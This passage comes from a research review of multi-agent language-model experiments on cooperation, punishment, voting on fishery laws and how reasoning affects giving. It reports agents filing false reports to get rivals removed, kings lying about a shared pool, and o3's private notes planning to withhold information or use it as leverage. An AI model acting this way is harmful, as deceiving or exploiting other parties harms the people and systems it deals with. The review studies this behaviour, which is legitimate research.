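| 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 2 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 1 easy-going, 3 reluctant | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers remain |

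The agents followed their strategies reliably in all conditions, so the penalty determined the outcome. Under the copying rule, the penalty affects how likely a punished agent is to copy its punisher. Leaving the meals aside, if the punished agent loses 3 points and the punisher loses 1, the punished agent is 2 points behind and copies the punisher with a probability of 88%. If it loses 6 and the punisher still loses 1, the probability is 99%. If both lose the same amount, the probability falls to 50%, and the advantage of the expensive meal can then make agents more likely to copy defectors.

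Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that the model chose penalties that were too small, but they do not report them. They also report only strategies, not how often agents ordered each meal. Reluctant cooperators cooperate after someone punishes them, so a population of them could still order some cheap meals.

With eight agents and one run per combination, chance must also have affected the results. Once nobody defects and everybody punishes when necessary, moralists and punishers earn the same, so random copying alone determines which becomes more common. That may be why the larger penalty led moralists to take over in one population but not the other. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

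The experiment shows that punishment can spread when enough agents are already willing to punish and the penalty is large enough. But half or more of the agents started with instructions to punish at a loss to themselves, so the experiment leaves out the hardest part of costly punishment, which is whether a model would volunteer to do it.

### Reporting an overfisher

Some enforcement systems let agents help punish rule-breakers without giving anything up. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for example, Ye and Steinhardt let agents report rule-breakers to the program, which can remove the offenders for the rest of the run. The researchers tested the system in three settings: advertising on social media, competition between chatbots, and a fishery adapted from GovSim.

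In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds at most 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 fish per round. The stock recovers fastest at half its maximum, adding 225 fish per round, so 20 agents could each take about 11 per round indefinitely. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery closes. Written rules call for sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches, and the agents can talk publicly before the first catch and throughout the game.

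Half the agents in each group were meant to follow the rules, and half were likely to break them. For the second half, Ye and Steinhardt either trained a model on harmful material unrelated to the game, such as bad medical advice, or told it to win no matter what. In the simplest version of the system, the program removed any agent that another agent reported.

This version gave harmful agents a new way to compete. In advertising and the chatbot contest, the specially trained agents often filed false reports, and the program removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that an agent competing for customers benefits from removing any competitor, whereas on a shared lake the heaviest fishers do the most damage. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports, even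 in the fishery, that most agents were gone within three rounds.

The researchers then compared methods of handling reports. The scores below measure how well each method picked out rule-breakers in the fishery. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| What the program does with a report | Harmful agents trained on unrelated material | Harmful agents told to win at all costs | Harmful agents told to misuse reports |
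|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the reported agent | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Has a small language model check the report first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if the report fails | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Weighs it by the reporter's record | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

In the last two rows, every agent has a reliability score that starts at two thirds. True reports raise it and false ones lower it. The program checks a complaint only when the combined reliability of the agents making it is high enough. Under the simpler rule, an agent with two true and two false reports has a score of 4/7, or 0.57. The other rule counts each false report three times as much as a true one and gives each further false report more weight than the last, so the same agent's score is 4/14, or 0.29.

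Penalties that grew gave the most dependable results, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and harmful agent, though no method was best in all of them. Removing unsuccessful reporters worked very well against agents that set out to misuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

These scores measure which agents the program removed, not whether the fish survived. A lake might recover because fewer agents are left to fish, even if the program removed the wrong ones. The scores also depend on another language model's judgement of who broke the rules. That judgement agreed with a stronger model's for 81% to 89% of agents.

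### What a penalty has to do

For a selfish agent, a penalty works if defecting costs more than it gains:

*d* × (*P* − *Q*) > *g*.

Here *g* is the gain from defecting, and *d* is the damage done by one unit of punishment. *P* is the number of units an agent expects to receive if it defects, and *Q* the number if it cooperates. In the round with one free rider and six punishers, *g* is 15.4, *d* is 3, *P* is 6 and *Q* is 0, so the penalty of 18 outweighs the gain from defecting.

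The effect of a heavier penalty therefore depends on who is punished. Doubling the damage helps only if defectors receive more punishment than cooperators. Three of Teo's models punished contributors more, and in that case a heavier penalty makes contributing even less attractive. False reports also discourage cooperation, because an agent that may lose its place whatever it does has less reason to follow the rules.

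Punishment also requires agents that are willing to pay for it. In the seven-agent game, each contributor pays 1 token to punish the free rider, and gains 4.6 tokens in every later round in which the free rider contributes everything instead of nothing. The group benefits if the free rider changes its behaviour, but otherwise the punishers lose a token each time and get nothing back. A contributor does better still if it leaves the punishing to others and enough of them punish. Free reports avoid this problem, but checking them takes resources that somebody has to provide.

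An agent can respond to a penalty only if it knows about the penalty before acting. *P* and *Q* are expectations, so a warning might have been enough for Claude agents in the donor game, and Teo's agents may have had nothing to respond to. The o3-mini agents that gave a fixed amount whatever happened were also unlikely to be deterred.

Removing a fisher from the lake stops it from catching fish, whether or not it has learned anything. However, the program has to judge agents accurately, because a rule-abiding agent removed by mistake cannot return in a later round.

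## Can agents write rules that save a shared resource?

In the fishery where agents could report overfishers, the researchers decided what counted as an offence and what happened to the offender. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) leaves both decisions to the agents. In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the GovSim fishery, agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and are then governed by those that pass.

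### From proposal to law

Five copies of one model fish the lake for up to 12 rounds, and the remaining fish double after each round, as in GovSim. Unlike in GovSim, each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings. If it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law as a Python program. A law can change catch limits, penalties for exceeding them, agents' savings, a common treasury and who belongs to the group. A checker first runs the law on a copy of the game. It rejects laws that create resources from nothing or set a catch limit so low that an agent must starve. The agent that proposed a rejected law gets two chances to fix it. Laws may expel agents as long as at least one remains.

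Voters see a one-sentence summary of each law and a preview of its immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". A law that wins a majority runs again in every later round until the agents repeal it. Unlike a promise, a catch limit binds the agents that voted for it, because the program takes back any excess catch by default.

### Enough for five, or only for four

Five agents need 35 units a round. Rehm tested them on three lakes, all of which start with 100 units.

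| | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Left after feeding five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Stays at 100 | 50 | 15 |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | −2.5 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | −7 |

Under duress, capacity falls by no more than 15 units a round, so the early rounds still yield a surplus. If the group takes half the capacity every round, its catches add up to 50 + 42.5 + 35 + 9 × 32.5 = 420 units, exactly what five agents need for 12 rounds. They can all survive, but only if they save the whole surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the same sum is 379.5 units.

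Once the lake's capacity has fallen to 56 units, five agents who together take 35 units a round leave 21, which double to 42. Their next catch leaves 7, which double to 14, too little for everyone in the third round. Four agents together take only 28 units a round, and the remaining 28 double back to 56 every time.

Rehm tested eight models, with five runs per model in each condition. The main measure is the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expelled agents don't count as starved, so a run in which the group expels four members and feeds the fifth counts as a success.

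Under abundance, the success rate rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them. The difference was significant before correction for Rehm's six comparisons (*p* = .035) but not after (*p* = .211). Under duress, the rate was 5% with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, it was 0% without laws and 2.5% (one run in 40) with them.

The table gives success rates by model. The last three columns cover variations on the fatal setting: longer reasoning, a starting treasury of 100 units, and a single ruler who could enact laws without a vote.

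| Model | Abundance, no laws | Abundance, laws | Fatal, laws | Longer reasoning | Treasury | Single ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
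| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| All | 52.5% | 75.0% | 2.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained most from laws under abundance. Without them, its agents overfished in every round and emptied the lake in less than three rounds on average. Without laws, Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished and every run lasted 12 rounds, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still alive at the end. The others had starved even though the lake was well stocked, and laws did not prevent this.

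### Why the agents voted no

Agents often proposed laws that would have reduced the number of agents to feed, then voted them down. In the ordinary runs with laws, they made 2,171 valid proposals across the three settings and enacted 531 of them.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
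| Expulsion, with nobody named in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Almost all expulsion laws selected agents by a rule, such as removing the newest members, rather than by name. The preview then showed which agents the rule would expel. If a law applied only when the lake's stock was below a certain level, and the stock was still above it, the preview listed no one.

Self-interest explains part of the opposition. Under fatal scarcity, without longer reasoning, agents that proposed expulsion laws voted for them 66% of the time when the preview named only other agents, and 19% of the time when it named the proposer. But even agents that a law would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for agents facing expulsion.

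Voters also had good reason to reject some of the laws. Of the 118 laws whose previews listed victims under fatal scarcity, 91 would have expelled two or more agents, though expelling one is enough on a full lake of 56 units. A depleted lake may require expelling more, but voters could reasonably have wanted a milder law. Only one of the 91 passed, and a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent wrote it. It expelled four agents, including its author, and three of the four voted for it. This was also the only ordinary run under fatal scarcity that succeeded.

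To test how much the preview mattered, Rehm replayed the vote on one law and varied when it would take effect. Once the stock falls below a threshold, the law limits every agent to the minimum catch it needs and expels any agent that still catches less than that. In one version the threshold was above the current stock, so the preview showed which agent would be expelled. In another the threshold was 10 units, so the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effects.

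The law received 8.3% of individual votes when the preview named the victim and 54.7% when the expulsion was deferred. If five agents voted independently at those rates, a majority would approve the law about 0.5% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second.

Most voters noticed the expulsion. Of those voting on a deferred version, about two thirds mentioned it in their reasons when they saw only the summary, and 80% did when they saw the full code. Adding a truthful line naming the agent who would be expelled cut approval to 32.6%. In a follow-up test, this line lowered approval from 53.8% to 15.3% when the voter would be expelled, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when a colleague would be. Approval of an immediate expulsion was only 15% even when the preview named no one, so timing mattered more than the name.

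Deferring the expulsion also makes it uncertain, since the stock may never fall to 10 units. Accepting a rule that may never hurt anyone is different from choosing someone to expel today, and the experiment does not separate the effect of delay from the effect of uncertainty.

The deferred law would also have come too late. With 10 units in the lake, even a lone agent that takes the 7 it needs leaves only 3, which double to 6, so it starves the next round unless it has savings. In the fatal runs, all seven groups that first expelled someone in the first three rounds succeeded, but only one of the six that waited until round seven or later did. The groups that acted early may have been doing better anyway, so it isn't clear from so few runs how much timing matters.

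Agents' reluctance to expel one another also varies with what the ballot and prompt say, so the 8.3% is not a fixed measure of it. In a separate test, the ballot explained whether the lake could support five agents and proposed expelling one named colleague. Averaged over the three settings, half the votes were in favour. Short notes in the prompt also had large effects. Under fatal scarcity, 34% of voters accepted their own expulsion when the prompt had no note, 91% when a note praised sacrifice for the community, and 2.5% when a note urged them to put their own survival first.

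### Reasoning, reserves and a ruler

Longer reasoning raised the success rate under fatal scarcity to 27.5% because agents passed more laws. They enacted 47 of the 156 expulsion laws proposed, compared with 5 of 147 in ordinary runs, and all 11 successful groups had expelled members. The 15 groups that lasted 12 rounds, whether or not any members starved, had about 2.2 agents left on average, although a full lake could feed four. Mistral Large 3's result probably reflects ordinary play because its hosting service did not support longer reasoning.

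Groups with the treasury also succeeded 11 times, but in ten of those successes all five agents remained. The treasury's 100 units were more than enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for 12 rounds, but groups could distribute them only through a law. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups proposed no laws, and none of them succeeded. The treasury results show that some models can agree to share a reserve, which is easier than deciding who must leave.

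With a single ruler, a vote could no longer block a law, and all 32 expulsion laws that rulers proposed took effect. But a ruler still had to write a suitable law in time, and only 15% of runs succeeded, which was not clearly better than under majority rule (*p* = .062). Rulers enacted 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 when agents reasoned longer and voted.

### Rules from discussion and rules from a search

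Agents in another experiment also avoided harsh rules, even though the only loss from punishment would have been tokens. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote during a game with rules that a computer search had found beforehand. The agents were six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model.

In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round, and the common fund normally grew by half. Agents could spend 1 token to take 3 from another agent. Every ten rounds the program eliminated the poorest agent. In groups that deliberated, agents could propose new rules every ten rounds and adopt them by majority vote. Other groups received a fixed set of rules from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly varied candidate rules and a program selected those that scored best.

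The search produced instructions to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who gave less. In 30 deliberations, agents never proposed paying to punish. However, only ten of those deliberations were about public goods games. The rest were about a grid building task and a trading market, and the moves described for these did not include paying to punish. The deliberating agents did propose other penalties, such as a 5% charge for contributing too little, but compliance was voluntary.

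Niranjani and colleagues argue that self-governing agents are reluctant to authorise sanctions against their own members. The search also had the advantage of scoring rules before the final game, while deliberating agents had to write theirs as they played. Any token an agent spent on punishment brought it closer to elimination as the poorest player.

A score for productivity, survival and lack of harm favoured the evolved rules in the building task and the ordinary public goods game. In trading, neither set of rules made a clear difference. Niranjani and colleagues then changed how much the common fund multiplied contributions, without updating the evolved rules:

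| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, agents who each contribute 10 tokens get back only 7.5 each. Under the evolved rules, they still had to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't. Deliberating agents knew the multiplier and wrote rules that suited it better.

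The experiment doesn't show that punishment made the evolved rules succeed at the original multiplier. A model might contribute 10 tokens just because the rules required it. Running the same rules without the instruction to punish would test this.

### Norms that no program enforces

Rules can also help when no program carries them out. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents voted each round on a norm written in plain language. The software announced the winning norm, but agents decided whether to follow it and whether to give up some of their own payoff to punish someone. They could also see how well some of the others were doing and imitate them. They had no formula for their payoffs and had to learn from experience how fishing affected the lake.

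Each run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved or after 50 rounds. On a lake where the stock recovered quickly, DeepSeek-R1's groups often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than those of any other model. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some smaller models did worse when they started with unselfish norms, because their agents sometimes caught too little and starved, as Mistral Large 3's agents did in Rehm's experiment.

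Using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, Gupta and colleagues tested how the vote and information about successful peers affected survival by removing one or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only the peer information lasted 17.6, and those with only the vote lasted 27.1. A shared norm gives every agent the same target, while imitation can spread overfishing because an agent that takes a large catch looks successful until the lake runs low.

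The benefit depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. Agents could punish one another in every version, so the results don't show whether the norm worked by itself or by helping agents decide whom to punish.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents voted for a leader whose plan guided the group, although each agent still chose its own catch. Electing a leader raised survival time by 128.6%.

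### When one agent can take what remains

A leader with the power to seize the resource had the opposite effect. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, and the game ends if less than $12 remains.

Three agents, called peasants, each take up to $30 without seeing what the others take. The king then sees their choices and may take everything that is left. The agents cannot talk to or punish one another.

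In each round an agent earns

*z*/3 + *L*/4,

where *z* is what it took and *L* is what all four left in the pool. Taking $3 therefore adds $1 to an agent's payoff but costs every member 75 cents. The taker gains 25 cents and each of the others loses 75.

Suppose the peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $5 + $15 = $20 and the pool refills, so he earns $240 over 12 rounds. A king who takes the whole $75 in the first round earns $25 and ends the game. Even a selfish king should therefore wait until the last round to seize the pool.

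Borah compared this game with one among four equals and one with a boss, who chooses last but can take no more than $30. In a fourth version, the king also told the peasants the size of the pool and could lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted 12 rounds, out of five for each model and game.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
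| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah tested five more models. Across all 11, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The boss had the same $30 limit as everyone else, so choosing last was enough to lower survival, but removing the limit lowered it much more.

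In the surviving runs that Borah charts for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, which is close to the calculated best strategy. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what remained, and the game ended after one round. The same model chose a sustainable share on every question of a written test, so ignorance of the limit does not explain its behaviour. The peasants could not save the pool by taking less, because that only left more for the king to take.

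### Rules that changed something

The agents' own laws helped most clearly on the abundant lake, where a catch limit could prevent overfishing and still leave everyone enough to survive, though the corrected *p*-value makes this evidence suggestive. Under fatal scarcity, laws helped when they distributed an existing reserve or expelled members early enough. Voted norms and elected leaders apparently helped without binding anyone, so a rule does not need a program to enforce it if members are willing to follow a common plan.

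Many enacted laws had no meaningful effect. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents passed about 80% of the laws they proposed, none of which expelled anyone. Under fatal scarcity, their runs lasted exactly seven rounds with or without laws. Mistral Small 4's agents enacted a law to top up poor agents' savings from the treasury, but its program never deducted the money. The checker approved the law because no agent was poor enough to trigger a payment during the test. When an agent later became poor enough, the checker cancelled the payment because it created resources from nothing.

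Deferred expulsion laws often had no effect either. Of the 66 that agents enacted across Rehm's experiments, only 24 were in runs where anyone was later expelled. Checking a law against several possible futures, including an almost empty lake, would have exposed the faulty welfare payment and the expulsions that came too late. It would also have shown voters who was likely to be expelled, and they might then have rejected the law.

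## Why do models differ, and does stronger reasoning help?

Models have behaved very differently under the same rules. For example, laws helped groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal on the abundant lake but did nothing for groups of Mistral Large 3. One possible reason is that companies train their models differently, which gives each company's models a lasting cooperative or competitive character.

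The rankings so far don't support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and GPT-4o last in the 2024 donor game, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini later came out as the most cooperative of four newer models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tracked such changes more widely, with 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. These are cooperation rates in a prisoner's dilemma that lasted ten rounds:

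| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

The steeper fall that Affonso emphasises for OpenAI, to 1.5%, is for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size matters as well as generation. Anthropic's four larger models were the most alike, cooperating 69% to 71.5% of the time, while its two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time.

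Affonso still finds that the company that made a model predicts its cooperation better than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation does. But for OpenAI and Google, a prediction based on one generation's record would have been wrong about the next.

### Four Chinese laboratories

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tests whether models from Chinese laboratories behave alike. It repeats the earlier test of Western models, in which aggressive, cooperative and neutral players compete under the Moran process, except that GPT-5.4 Mini translated all 1,800 strategies into code. Differences in the models' programming skill therefore can't affect the comparison.

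The first three columns of results give the percentage of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive players, then the percentage that ended with only cooperative ones. The runs in these columns began with four players of each kind. In the last column, eight of the 12 players were aggressive at the start.

| Model | Direct prompt | Real-world situation | Self-criticism | Aggressive takeovers from a majority, direct prompt |
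|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 47 | 13 / 41 | 16 / 39 | 37% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 49 | 21 / 37 | 23 / 46 | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 49 | 18 / 42 | 13 / 48 | 17% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 46 | 14 / 44 | 12 / 44 | 19% |

When players made no mistakes, the takeover rate for aggressive players from a balanced start was always below the 33% expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, they took over in 25% to 44% of runs from a balanced start and in 55% to 80% of runs when they began as a majority.

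DeepSeek and GLM each differed significantly from Kimi and Qwen under the direct prompt with a balanced start. Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively sorts the models into these two pairs and concludes that cooperation depends on the laboratory, not the country. The average rate of aggressive takeovers was 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models.

The pairs don't hold when the prompt changes. In the real-world situation, DeepSeek had the lowest rate of aggressive takeovers and Kimi the second highest. The experiment also included only one model from each laboratory, so it can't distinguish traits shared by a laboratory's models from those of a single model. In the Western test, two Google models had rates of 2% and 14%, a larger gap than between any two of the Chinese models with the same prompt.

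A low rate also doesn't mean that a model writes peaceful strategies. With the direct prompt, Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated and earned about 1 point per round against everyone, which was too little for them to spread. Some of GPT-5.4 Mini's success came from the same weakness.

To check the translation, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 re-translate eight of the 75 strategies in each set. The leading attitude changed in five of the 12 combinations, always between cooperative and neutral. Aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 percentage points, which Zúñiga Bolívar counts as stable. But 4 points is half the gap between the highest and lowest models with the direct prompt, and only about a tenth of the strategies were replaced.

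### Forgiveness and retaliation

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) had models choose one move at a time, so it could directly measure how a model treats a partner that has just betrayed it. Takeover rates do not show this. In six of the seven tournaments, the 24 players were two copies each of one OpenAI model, one Google model and ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. All players met one another in each of five phases. Between phases, the more successful kinds gained copies and the others lost them.

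The payoffs were the same as in the Moran-process tests, so cooperating with a partner that never forgives a defection is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The players knew the chance that a match would end after each round. Cooperation could be worthwhile when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%, but not when it was 75%.

| Cooperation rate | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
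|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |

Gemini's behaviour fits this threshold. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. Matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all choices were opening moves.

Claude 3 Haiku took part only in the last tournament. It began with four copies each of the three language models, a program that infers its opponent's strategy, and a player that moves at random. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round.

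| Previous round | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 98.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Only the opponent defected | 62.6% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| Only the model defected | 64.7% | 32.3% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 39.7% | 16.3% | 15.1% |

Claude was the most forgiving and Gemini the quickest to retaliate. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three.

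The models' ranking on forgiveness was more stable than their forgiveness rates. GPT-4o-mini forgave a defection 47.3% of the time in this tournament but 15.5% against mostly classic strategies, even though matches had the same chance of ending. Gemini was less forgiving than GPT-4o-mini in every tournament they shared. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and Claude's profile comes from a single tournament.

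These profiles seem to be specific to model versions. In 2025, OpenAI's small model was trusting and Google's was exploitative, but among the newer small models in Affonso's comparison, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini.

### Giving without thinking

A model's ability might explain the differences better than the company that made it, but the evidence on ability appears to conflict. In the original fishery, the few groups that survived consisted of the strongest models. Borah also found that models that did well on a written test of sustainable catches preserved the pool when all agents had equal power. That result is based on six models, only one of which failed, and is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.091). But in public goods games, the reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested contributed less than ordinary ones.

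*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) examines how reasoning affects a single choice. Each of four players either keeps 100 points or contributes them to a fund, which is doubled and split equally among all four. Contributing therefore leaves a player 50 points worse off than keeping the points, but if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200.

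GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in 33 when it first had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced contributions by 57.7%.

The researchers then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies, again with 100 trials each. In their prisoner's dilemma, a model cooperated by giving 100 points to its partner, who received 200.

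| Ordinary model → reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without it. Only the Claude pair in the table compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and the effect there was small. In the other pairs, the two models may also differ in their training.

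Reasoning models punished less than non-reasoning models in some comparisons but not in others. When a third player had taken points from someone else, o1 paid to punish the offender in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, however, punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. These totals appear to count only what the group gained beyond what it would have had if every member had kept all their points, a gain of at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 members earned less overall. The two models' contributions also became closer over time, as GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more.

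### Why foresight could work both ways

Better reasoning could save a lake and empty a common fund for the same reason. The argument has four premises:

1. Reasoning helps a model see how its choice affects its own payoff, including later.
2. The model then chooses what pays it most.
3. In a fishery, overfishing shrinks the harvester's own future catch, so restraint can pay.
4. In a one-shot public goods game, a contribution returns less than it costs, and no later round can make up the difference.

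If all four hold, a model that reasons better will preserve the lake and keep its points. The claim about one-shot games follows from simple arithmetic, but the claim about fisheries holds only if the others also limit their catch and enough months remain.

The assumption that models pursue their own payoff is weaker. Li and Shirado's prompts did not tell the models to earn as much as possible. In one published example, the last reasoning step GPT-4o listed was to ensure self-interest, so reasoning introduced a selfish goal as well as a calculation. Claude's reasoning evidently led it to contribute in most trials.

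The best support comes from the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning never gave when nobody would hear about it and always gave when recipients could report it. The agents were instructed to pursue their long-term payoff, and giving was profitable only when recipients could report it.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models such as Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly than ordinary models to how a partner played. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation.

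Repeated public goods games fit this explanation less well, because others can react to a free rider, so contributing may earn an agent more over time. The o1-mini agents that stopped contributing over 15 rounds earned less than they could have by cooperating. To explain their behavior, we also have to assume that they underestimated how others would respond, or that they correctly expected others to free ride too.

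### Cases that fit badly

Some models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it, and selfish foresight gives them no clear reason to do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested ten copies of a model on tasks that required information held by the others. Agents kept any information they sent, so they lost nothing by sharing it, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The table shows the number of tasks completed in 20 rounds, as a percentage of the number achieved by perfect play.

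| Model | Ordinary play | Program makes all requests | Program answers all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

o3 did almost everything right once the program answered all requests, so the tasks themselves were not its main problem. 39% of its private notes included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude's did. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output. Explicit instructions to request, send and submit raised its output by 83%.

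The middle column is a less certain measure of willingness to help. Automatic requests should have made the work easier, but o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%, so the number of requests may have caused difficulty. Across all eight models, general ability barely correlated with the group's performance (*r* = 0.16).

Longer reasoning also helped some of Rehm's groups under fatal scarcity, because those groups passed more laws expelling members. A selfish agent might vote for a law that expels another member, but not for one that expels itself. The explanation therefore has to account for who loses, as well as how far ahead the agents can predict.

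The effect of reasoning can also differ within one model. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), agents played repeated games with instructions to maximise their long-run payoff. Writing out its reasoning lowered Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation by 93 percentage points in a trust game. However, some capable models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, with or without written reasoning.

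Greater ability therefore helps in some dilemmas and hurts in others, but the payoffs alone do not predict which. The model's goals also matter, and these may depend on its training.

### Where the goals come from

Li and Shirado offer two explanations, which they did not test. Models may give spontaneously because developers train them with human feedback to behave prosocially, and reasoning techniques may have a competitive bias because they originated in games such as poker.

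Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared successive stages of training directly. They took seven families of small open-weights models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and had copies of each version play one another for 200 rounds. These are average contribution rates in a public goods game when agents could see up to 40 past rounds:

| Training so far | A contributed unit returns 0.8 to its giver | It returns 0.4 |
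|---|---|---|
| Predicting text only | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Also example answers | 43.2% | 33.7% |
| Also preferences or rewards | 42.2% | 31.4% |

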